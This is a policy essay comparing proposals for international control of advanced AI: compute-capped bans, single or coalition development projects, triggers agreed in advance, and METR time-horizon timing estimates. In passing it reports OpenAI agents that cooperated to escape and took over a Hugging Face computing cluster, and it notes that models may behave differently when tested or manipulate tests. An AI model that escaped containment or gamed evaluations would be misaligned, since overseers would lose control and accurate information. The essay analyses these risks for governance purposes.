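The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its members would postpone superintelligence until they could build it safely, which might take decades.

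The main limit applies to the number of computing operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

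The upper limit is about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

To enforce the limits, members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, and owners would have to switch them off if the inspectors could not determine this. Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

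The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. Members would control or ban work on more efficient training, training spread across many sites, new approaches to AI and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where the most relevant ones work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. As a precedent, they cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

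An Executive Council would govern and fund the coalition. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every decision, and either could veto the work of the technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the staff could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, which would give those states a reason to join. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

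*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed the same upper limit as the draft. It would have banned AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulated those above 10²¹, with yearly reviews. It was stricter than the draft in one way, since it also forbade states to possess or use systems above the cap. But it only obliged states to negotiate about an agency to enforce it.

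### The case for acting now

Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that governments can enforce a ban while chip production is highly concentrated, but that better algorithms and hardware could remove this advantage within a few years. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published two days after the Call for Control, he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

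Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, so inspectors must also monitor how people use finished models, which is harder and more invasive. The draft assumes that models had not reached this point in August 2025. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote in October that AI coding agents already played a crucial role in AI engineering. The draft may therefore need stricter monitoring than its designers planned.

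A ban has some public support. About 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for one, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), and Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits. Miotti points out that many people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was politically impossible, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is encouraging, but a ban on superintelligence would need a better one. Four more countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or after leaving it, and Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence could be fatal.

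### Whether inspectors could enforce a ban

The table shows the draft's estimates of how long a hidden cluster of H100s would take to reach the upper limit, assuming the chips run at half their maximum speed in a fast, low-precision number format.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
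| 100 | 117 days | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Members need not declare it |

Someone cheating with 1,000 chips could thus break the limit before anyone noticed. That alone would not be a disaster, because the limit is well below what the largest existing models needed. A training run a thousand times larger would take the same cluster 32 years. The low limit therefore gives inspectors plenty of time, as long as algorithms do not improve.

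Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Five years at that rate would cut it by a factor of 243, shortening the 32-year run to 48 days. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing at which a policy stops working. If research continued, the ban would probably reach that point within a few years, so the plan depends on the research restrictions at least as much as on the chip controls.

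Research is also the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A follow-up study, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), examines how inspectors could verify restrictions on research but leaves open which research the restrictions should cover. This choice matters because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train might also work for a general one.

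Another weakness of the draft would be easier to fix. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection on demand goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely on their own intelligence services, which might detect a violation that the Council refused to investigate.

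Even good detection may come too late for a country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies an imagined American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040 and concludes that such an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. This is the same condition as in the repeated game. It favours an early halt, because the closer both countries are to superintelligence when they stop, the less time either has to respond if the other starts again.

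### Lost benefits and the end of a ban

A long halt would delay the new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth that better AI might bring. The draft reduces this loss by allowing existing models and many specialised ones. The size of the remaining loss would depend on how much safer the delay makes AI, and people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much loss is acceptable.

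Governments would also want to know when the ban would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that conditions that capture the real danger are usually hard to verify, while a fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor measure of safety. AI companies would lobby to have the conditions declared met, and others might try to keep the ban after it had served its purpose.

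Finke recommends a compromise in which a new organisation would have a fixed initial period to work out when development could safely resume. States could leave before the period ended in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. These terms protect the other members, but a government that sees no acceptable way out may refuse to join, or may cheat instead of leaving.

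### The risk of escalation

Under Article XII of the draft, members could use sabotage or military strikes to stop a state from building superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. They would normally try sanctions first, but in an emergency any member could act alone and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues put this in writing because they think a clear threat deters better and makes misuse easier to prevent.

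The legal basis for striking data centres is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Members could promise not to treat justified strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind non-members. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do, so a strike on their data centres could start a nuclear war.

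A race without any agreement could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happens. The draft would probably make such a crisis less likely by slowing both sides, but it would also commit its members to consider force if the agreement broke down.

### A CERN for AI

Other proposals would let development continue in a single international project. Their usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve countries founded in 1954 to share equipment that none could easily afford alone. The comparison suits a shared research centre, such as the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described, better than a project that would be the only one of its kind.

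*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one institution do all research on advanced AI. Member states would stop everyone else from training models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would check that other governments enforced the limit. The institution's researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and look for designs that they could prove safe. They would build more capable systems only if they succeeded.

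MAGIC would operate more like a nuclear weapons laboratory than like CERN. CERN has no legal monopoly on particle accelerators, does no military work and publishes its results. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet, divide its staff into separate teams and punish leaks with prison. Even safety research would have to be secret, because a method for making a small model more capable could also make existing large models much more powerful.

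Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy conflicts with their promise of wide membership. They suggest that all countries could take part in the ban while only selected people worked on the most sensitive research. Members would share the scientific results, perhaps starting with medical discoveries. They do not discuss whether governments would accept the proposal.

Miotti's *Taking control* (2025) would also have the same institution enforce the cap and maintain an emergency "kill switch" for AI elsewhere. A body that both builds AI and polices it has a conflict of interest. The United States had a similar arrangement for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress decided to split the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it was promoting the industry it regulated.

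### MacAskill's coalition

The philosopher William MacAskill set out a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). MacAskill calls it work in progress and does not plan to take it further. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Its lead over any competitor would let it slow down at dangerous moments.

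The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Members would not allow outside training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft ban, without the project's approval.

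Each government's votes would depend on its share. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders together 15 per cent, and 10 per cent would be reserved for all countries that kept to the rules. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

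This check would weaken if companies bought all 23 per cent and the two-thirds rule counted only the votes that governments could cast. The United States would then have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to meet the two-thirds rule alone. The only remaining restraint would be the need to win over five other founders, a requirement that the draft treaty text in MacAskill's appendix leaves out.

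Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally between countries and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion and about 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $260 million, plus about $6 for each inhabitant. The United States would pay about half the costs and receive a share worth roughly $1,500 per American. Countries in good standing could also buy access to the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty, which might be worth more to a small country than the money.

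### Who would control the project

The strongest objection to a single project is that its leaders could become too powerful. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* describes how this might happen. The project's governing board would, by default, have the final say over how its AI systems behave. If those systems quickly led to superintelligence, the board could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world before anyone could stop it.

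Forethought's plan contains several safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of every encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. The AI's instructions could not make it loyal to one person or country. MacAskill thinks a group of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any one of them, because each member would demand protection from the others.

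These measures might deter a gradual seizure of power but are less convincing against a sudden one. Under current methods, a developer has to decrypt a model before using it, and whoever controls the building could then try to copy it. American forces could also take over the data centres in the United States. If each founding country can use a kill switch alone, New Zealand, for example, could stop a project worth trillions of dollars during an unrelated dispute.

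MacAskill accepts that a centralised project brings a greater risk of abuse than well-regulated private development, but tentatively prefers it because a monopoly would reduce racing and allow more time for safety. Compared with a purely American project, it would also give other countries some control. This second argument is stronger because, as Rendall and colleagues note, an American monopoly could empower dictators within the United States, and even imperfect checks by allies would make this harder.

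A ban would concentrate power too, though less dangerously, because nobody would have a superintelligence to misuse. The two members of the Executive Council could amend the treaty for everyone without a vote by the other countries. They would also decide which countries could have chip factories.

### The three designs compared

| Dimension | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | Single developer (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Coalition project (Forethought) |
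|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty of unlimited duration with exact limits | Treaty with a ban on rival projects | Interim treaty, to be replaced later |
| Membership | United States and China, then as many as possible | Open to all countries | Nine founders, then others that invest |
| Staff and money | Technical staff, paid for by the Council's members | Leading scientists, with support from members | AI companies under contract, with members' investments |
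| Mandate | Limits on training, chips and research | All advanced AI research | Building AGI and then superintelligence |
| Verification | Inspectors, chip monitoring and intelligence services | Cloud companies' records and mutual checks | Oversight of large outside runs, with few details |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or strikes | Export controls on chips | Exclusion from AI trade |

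The ban has the most complete rules for catching violators, and the coalition project offers the most to those who comply. Both joint projects would still need much of the ban's monitoring and enforcement, because a monopoly lasts only if someone can find and stop competitors. The designs could also be adopted in sequence, since Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban.

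### Whether today's arrangements could lead there

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path to their treaty. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. Next they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Only then would they negotiate limits. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but the two governments have not announced the disclosures that would make later limits verifiable.

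The existing AI bodies could contribute test methods and scientific advice, but none has both the membership and the authority to provide the rest of what a ban or joint project would need. A ban would need a new founding bargain between the two leading countries. As long as the American government expects to win the AI race, it has little reason to accept equal limits.

Advocates of a ban reject this expectation. They believe that a country that built superintelligence would endanger itself along with everyone else, so racing while the other side held back would leave it worse off than mutual restraint. If both governments believed this, they would mostly comply without being forced to, and inspectors would mainly reassure them and watch for others who disagreed. Evidence that convinced leaders of the danger could therefore do more for a ban than another summit or working group.

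MacAskill's coalition could start without China, and it might grow more naturally out of intelligence alliances and coordinated export controls than out of the AI summits. It would still need the United States, whose companies already lead without foreign partners. MacAskill suggests that allies could persuade the United States to join by offering money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. China might see the project as an attempt to dominate it, and respond by speeding up its own work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the coalition could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Making China a founder would reduce that danger but require much the same bargain as a ban.

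MacAskill's treaty is temporary, so the coalition's founders would also have to trust a promise to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's European members could expect a stronger position at their second negotiation, but if AGI widened the American lead, the other founders of MacAskill's project would be in a weaker position at theirs. They would therefore need to secure their most important protections at the start.

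## Triggers agreed in advance

The fastest responses in earlier cases mostly followed shocks that nobody had planned for. Governments could instead agree in advance what would start the work, without waiting for a disaster. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing rule, for example, takes effect when supply falls by 7 per cent.

AI has no obvious unit for setting a trigger, as oil has the barrel. The Call for Control proposed that states convene when AI crossed capability thresholds, but it did not name any. Several earlier, more detailed proposals include attempts to define such thresholds.

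### The thresholds in the UN report

In its final report of 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body suggested three developments that might justify starting a formal process towards an international AI agency:

- the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of qualities that suggest superintelligence, which it did not see in the systems of 2024.

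The Advisory Body warned that waiting for a threat may make any response too late, because of AI's autonomy and opacity as well as its speed.

The first threshold is arguably met, because it requires only a prospect. According to the Institute for Progress, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together to escape and had taken over one of the company's computing clusters. This does not prove that they were impossible to contain. A government that wanted an agency could cite the incident, but opponents could say that better engineering would prevent a repeat.

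The 2026 intrusions do not meet the second threshold, because all of them were traced to known companies. Tracing an intrusion would be harder if someone ran a copy of a model with public weights.

Whether the third trigger has been met depends on what counts as a sign of superintelligence. Fist and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, and as regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics. Those are signs of superintelligence in some fields. But people still direct the research at the leading companies, so AI does not yet surpass humans at every cognitive task.

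On a literal reading, AI may already have crossed two of the three thresholds, but the UN has not begun a formal process. The Advisory Body left that decision to member states and proposed only that experts keep watch and that the scientific panel commission research on the question. A threshold has little force unless someone is responsible for declaring it crossed and the declaration leads to action.

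### A convention for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill's plan for Forethought, also unfinished, does specify who would decide that the trigger had been met and what would happen next. It concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then face new weapons, automated armies and a scramble for resources in space within months or a few years.

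The plan begins by defining a point that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had reached that point, guided by technical tests, figures on AI investment and economic statistics. The point should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country. But it should come late enough that politicians can see what is about to happen and use capable AI to help them deliberate.

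The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when the panel made its finding. During that month it would host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that existing law barely covers, such as limits on further AI development, ownership of resources in space, protection of democracy once armies and police need no people, and rights for digital beings. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it wrote most of the UN Charter.

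MacAskill argues that a defined starting point would turn a gradual process into an event that politicians and campaigners can organise around. A country with a clear lead would also lose fairly little of it by pausing. The Institute for Progress estimates the American lead over China at about eight months, so a one-month pause would use up about an eighth of it. In return, rivals would have less reason to steal models, interrupt supplies or attack first. American leaders might still refuse, since President Trump has already rejected a slowdown.

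A month is also very little time, since even the two narrow Chernobyl conventions took four months to negotiate. The meeting could succeed only if delegates arrived with nearly finished texts. MacAskill expects that agreeing in advance to hold it would encourage people to write them, in the same way that much of a country's constitution is drafted before the constitutional convention.

The plan works best if the explosion lasts from several months to a few years. If it took only weeks, it might be well under way before delegates met, although the pause could start automatically. A reader of the proposal commented that governments might instead wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually. Some might also promise large concessions because they expect never to have to make them.

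### The conditional treaty

According to MacAskill, the most compelling alternative to the convention is to write substantive rules as soon as possible. Under a conditional treaty, states would do this by agreeing on rules and inspections now, and a halt would take effect when the trigger is met.

Under an early version of this idea, published in *Time*, signatories including at least the United States and China would stop potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The proposal built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science*. A developer or government makes such a commitment in advance, and it takes effect if testers find a specified dangerous ability.

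*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the treaty further and gives it two triggers. The first is when a model's training exceeds a set amount of computing. National safety institutes or other public bodies would then have to test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. The second trigger is when the institutes find an unacceptable risk, in which case the state would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and unlike several proposals for a joint AI project, they make no exception for an international laboratory.

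Under the treaty, the institutes set the computing threshold. Other proposals for international agreements set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range, and would revise them as rarely as once a year or as often as every couple of months.

The second trigger is harder to define. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, it may answer difficult biology questions without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Luca Righetti, whose work they review, suggested designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help. Others would require developers to show that a model is safe, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

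The treaty would also give the institutes much more authority than they have now, and it would need to include China, which is outside their network. Although the treaty is designed to trigger action before a disaster, Scholefield and colleagues accept that governments may not agree to it until the public sees evidence of actual harm. They therefore recommend compulsory incident reports first.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

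In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues responded with a plan that would redirect research instead of halting it. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research, society's defences, or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

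Fist and colleagues would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing centre, set the thresholds after consulting companies, including foreign ones, and independent evaluators. The centre would also specify how much human oversight automated research needs. They want to raise its budget to at least $84 million a year, from the $15 million that Delo reported. They do not think current automation justifies a slowdown, and they think the exercise is mainly useful for planning how to respond to a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

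Crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources, so this trigger is weaker than the other two. It may also be easier for an American government to accept. Internationally, the United States and China would start by developing guidelines together through their new dialogue, while the network of testing institutes works with its Chinese counterparts. None of this requires a new organisation, though common thresholds would make it easier to give one a clear mandate later.

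Wagman (2026), who once chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact should set its triggers earlier, at specified warning signs that appear before the dangerous ability itself. These include a rapid rise in research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in chip use. If the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. Acting on earlier signs gives governments more time but also leads to more false alarms.

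### How far AI moves while governments negotiate

If an AI ability doubles every m months and an international body takes L months to build, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/m) before the body opens.

The usual estimate for m comes from METR, an independent group in California that tests AI models. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a human expert would need for them. METR (2026) reports that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate for the period since 2023, which is a faster doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158. The table applies both rates to earlier responses.

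| Response | Months | Growth if m is 7 months | Growth if m is 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to the two conventions | 5 | 0.7 doublings, 1.6 times | 1.2 doublings, 2.3 times |
| Creation of the Financial Action Task Force to its first standards | 9 | 1.3 doublings, 2.4 times | 2.1 doublings, 4.4 times |
| Oil embargo to the energy agency's treaty | 13 | 1.9 doublings, 3.6 times | 3.1 doublings, 8.4 times |
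| Eisenhower's speech to the IAEA's statute in force | 44 | 6.3 doublings, 78 times | 10.4 doublings, about 1,300 times |

We can also use the formula to find when a trigger would have to come. Suppose governments want a body in place by the time models can complete tasks that take an expert a month (an arbitrary choice), or about 167 working hours. If the body takes 44 months to build and m is seven months, they must start when the time horizon is 167/78, or about 2.1 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives roughly that time horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

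At the faster rate, governments would have had to start when the horizon was about seven and a half minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-4 at four minutes in March 2023 and its successor o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so the right moment would have fallen between those dates. Few governments would have agreed then to build an inspection agency. If the agency took only nine months to build, they could wait until the horizon reached 68 hours at the slower rate or 38 hours at the faster.

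L includes only the work that remains after the trigger, so governments can shorten L by preparing beforehand. That preparation may be more useful than finding the perfect threshold.

The estimates of m have serious limits. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. AI does worse on messier work. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and it considers results above 16 hours unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI handling much shorter tasks in real work, and that the length of those tasks is growing more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

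The measurements are also too imprecise for a legal trigger. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 26 months of progress at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. Danger also does not rise in proportion to the length of tasks a model can complete. A model could become able to help with a biological weapon after a small improvement, or still be unable to after several doublings.

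### Who decides that AI has crossed a line

Anthropic has its own threshold, and by the autumn of 2026 people disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before it reaches that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

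In August, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached the line. METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and published its results on 5 November.

It found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If only that part counts towards the threshold, the figure is about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is below two. But METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential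 RSI in 2027*.

Others cannot easily settle the question, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

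This dispute arose even though the company had written the rule, invited the evaluators and shared more than they expected. An international trigger would require American and Chinese officials to accept the same finding about a company in one of their countries, perhaps without seeing the evidence. They would also need to agree on how to define the threshold. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind lists its thresholds for automated research as not reached, but those thresholds and Anthropic's may not measure the same thing.

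A panel could at least prevent endless argument if its finding took effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it. The International Energy Agency's oil rule gives its secretariat a similar role. But governments accepted that rule when they all feared the same shortage, whereas the country that leads in AI would lose the most from a pause.

### Staying just below the line

Developers have a reason to stop just short of any threshold that brings burdensome duties. This is welcome if the threshold marks the danger itself, such as the ability to help a beginner make a weapon, but it is a problem if the threshold is only a rough proxy for the danger. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a company could stop its main training run at nine-tenths of that amount, then use more computing to improve the model in other ways. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether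 to count this later computing.

A company could also keep its best models to itself. METR detected much of the acceleration at Anthropic because it could see scores for unreleased models. A trigger based on public products would therefore activate late, and could encourage companies to delay releases while still using the models for research. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

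Governments could make evasion harder by using several measures together and requiring reports on internal models. They could also increase duties gradually, so that a developer gains little by staying just below any one threshold. A gradual increase would suit testing and reporting better than a pause, which must begin at a definite point.

### What crisis simulations add

Since governments have never used a trigger of this kind for AI, some researchers have turned to role-playing. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies as AI advances. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but challenges to the robustness of those agreements also recurred. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. This account draws on the experience of the people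 who ran the games, so it is better evidence of what players tend to try than of how often they would create a lasting institution.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which players act as senior US national security officials. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, they must respond to cyberattacks before they know whether a state, a criminal group or AI agents acting on their own are responsible. The UN's threshold for untraceable systems would be similarly hard to apply, because officials may need weeks to establish that no person or group is directing an attack. The exercises cannot show whether rival governments would agree to a common body, since all the players represent the US.

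Games can reveal gaps in a plan, such as a missing phone number or a decision that nobody has authority to make. They cannot show how likely real governments are to cooperate, because designers choose how fast AI advances and which crises occur, and players do not lose elections or markets when they accept a pause. Players can also announce an agency in an afternoon, without ratifying a treaty or securing funding.

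### Acting early or late

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any trigger. When a technology is new, people can still easily change how it develops, but they don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so established that changing it is slow and expensive.

MacAskill's two conditions for the threshold are meant to identify a moment between these extremes. The timing calculation suggests that no such moment may exist for a body that takes years to build, because governments would have to start before most of them were convinced of the danger. An immediate ban would avoid having to choose a moment, but governments would have to make the largest sacrifices when they had the least information.

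Governments can reduce the dilemma by starting some preparations without waiting for a trigger. They can agree on common definitions, collect incident reports, draft treaties and train inspectors, because little is lost if the danger proves smaller than expected. A trigger makes more sense for measures that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a pause in training or restrictions on chip sales. If governments postpone the preparations as well, the panel may declare that AI has crossed the line when there is no treaty to sign and nobody is ready to inspect.
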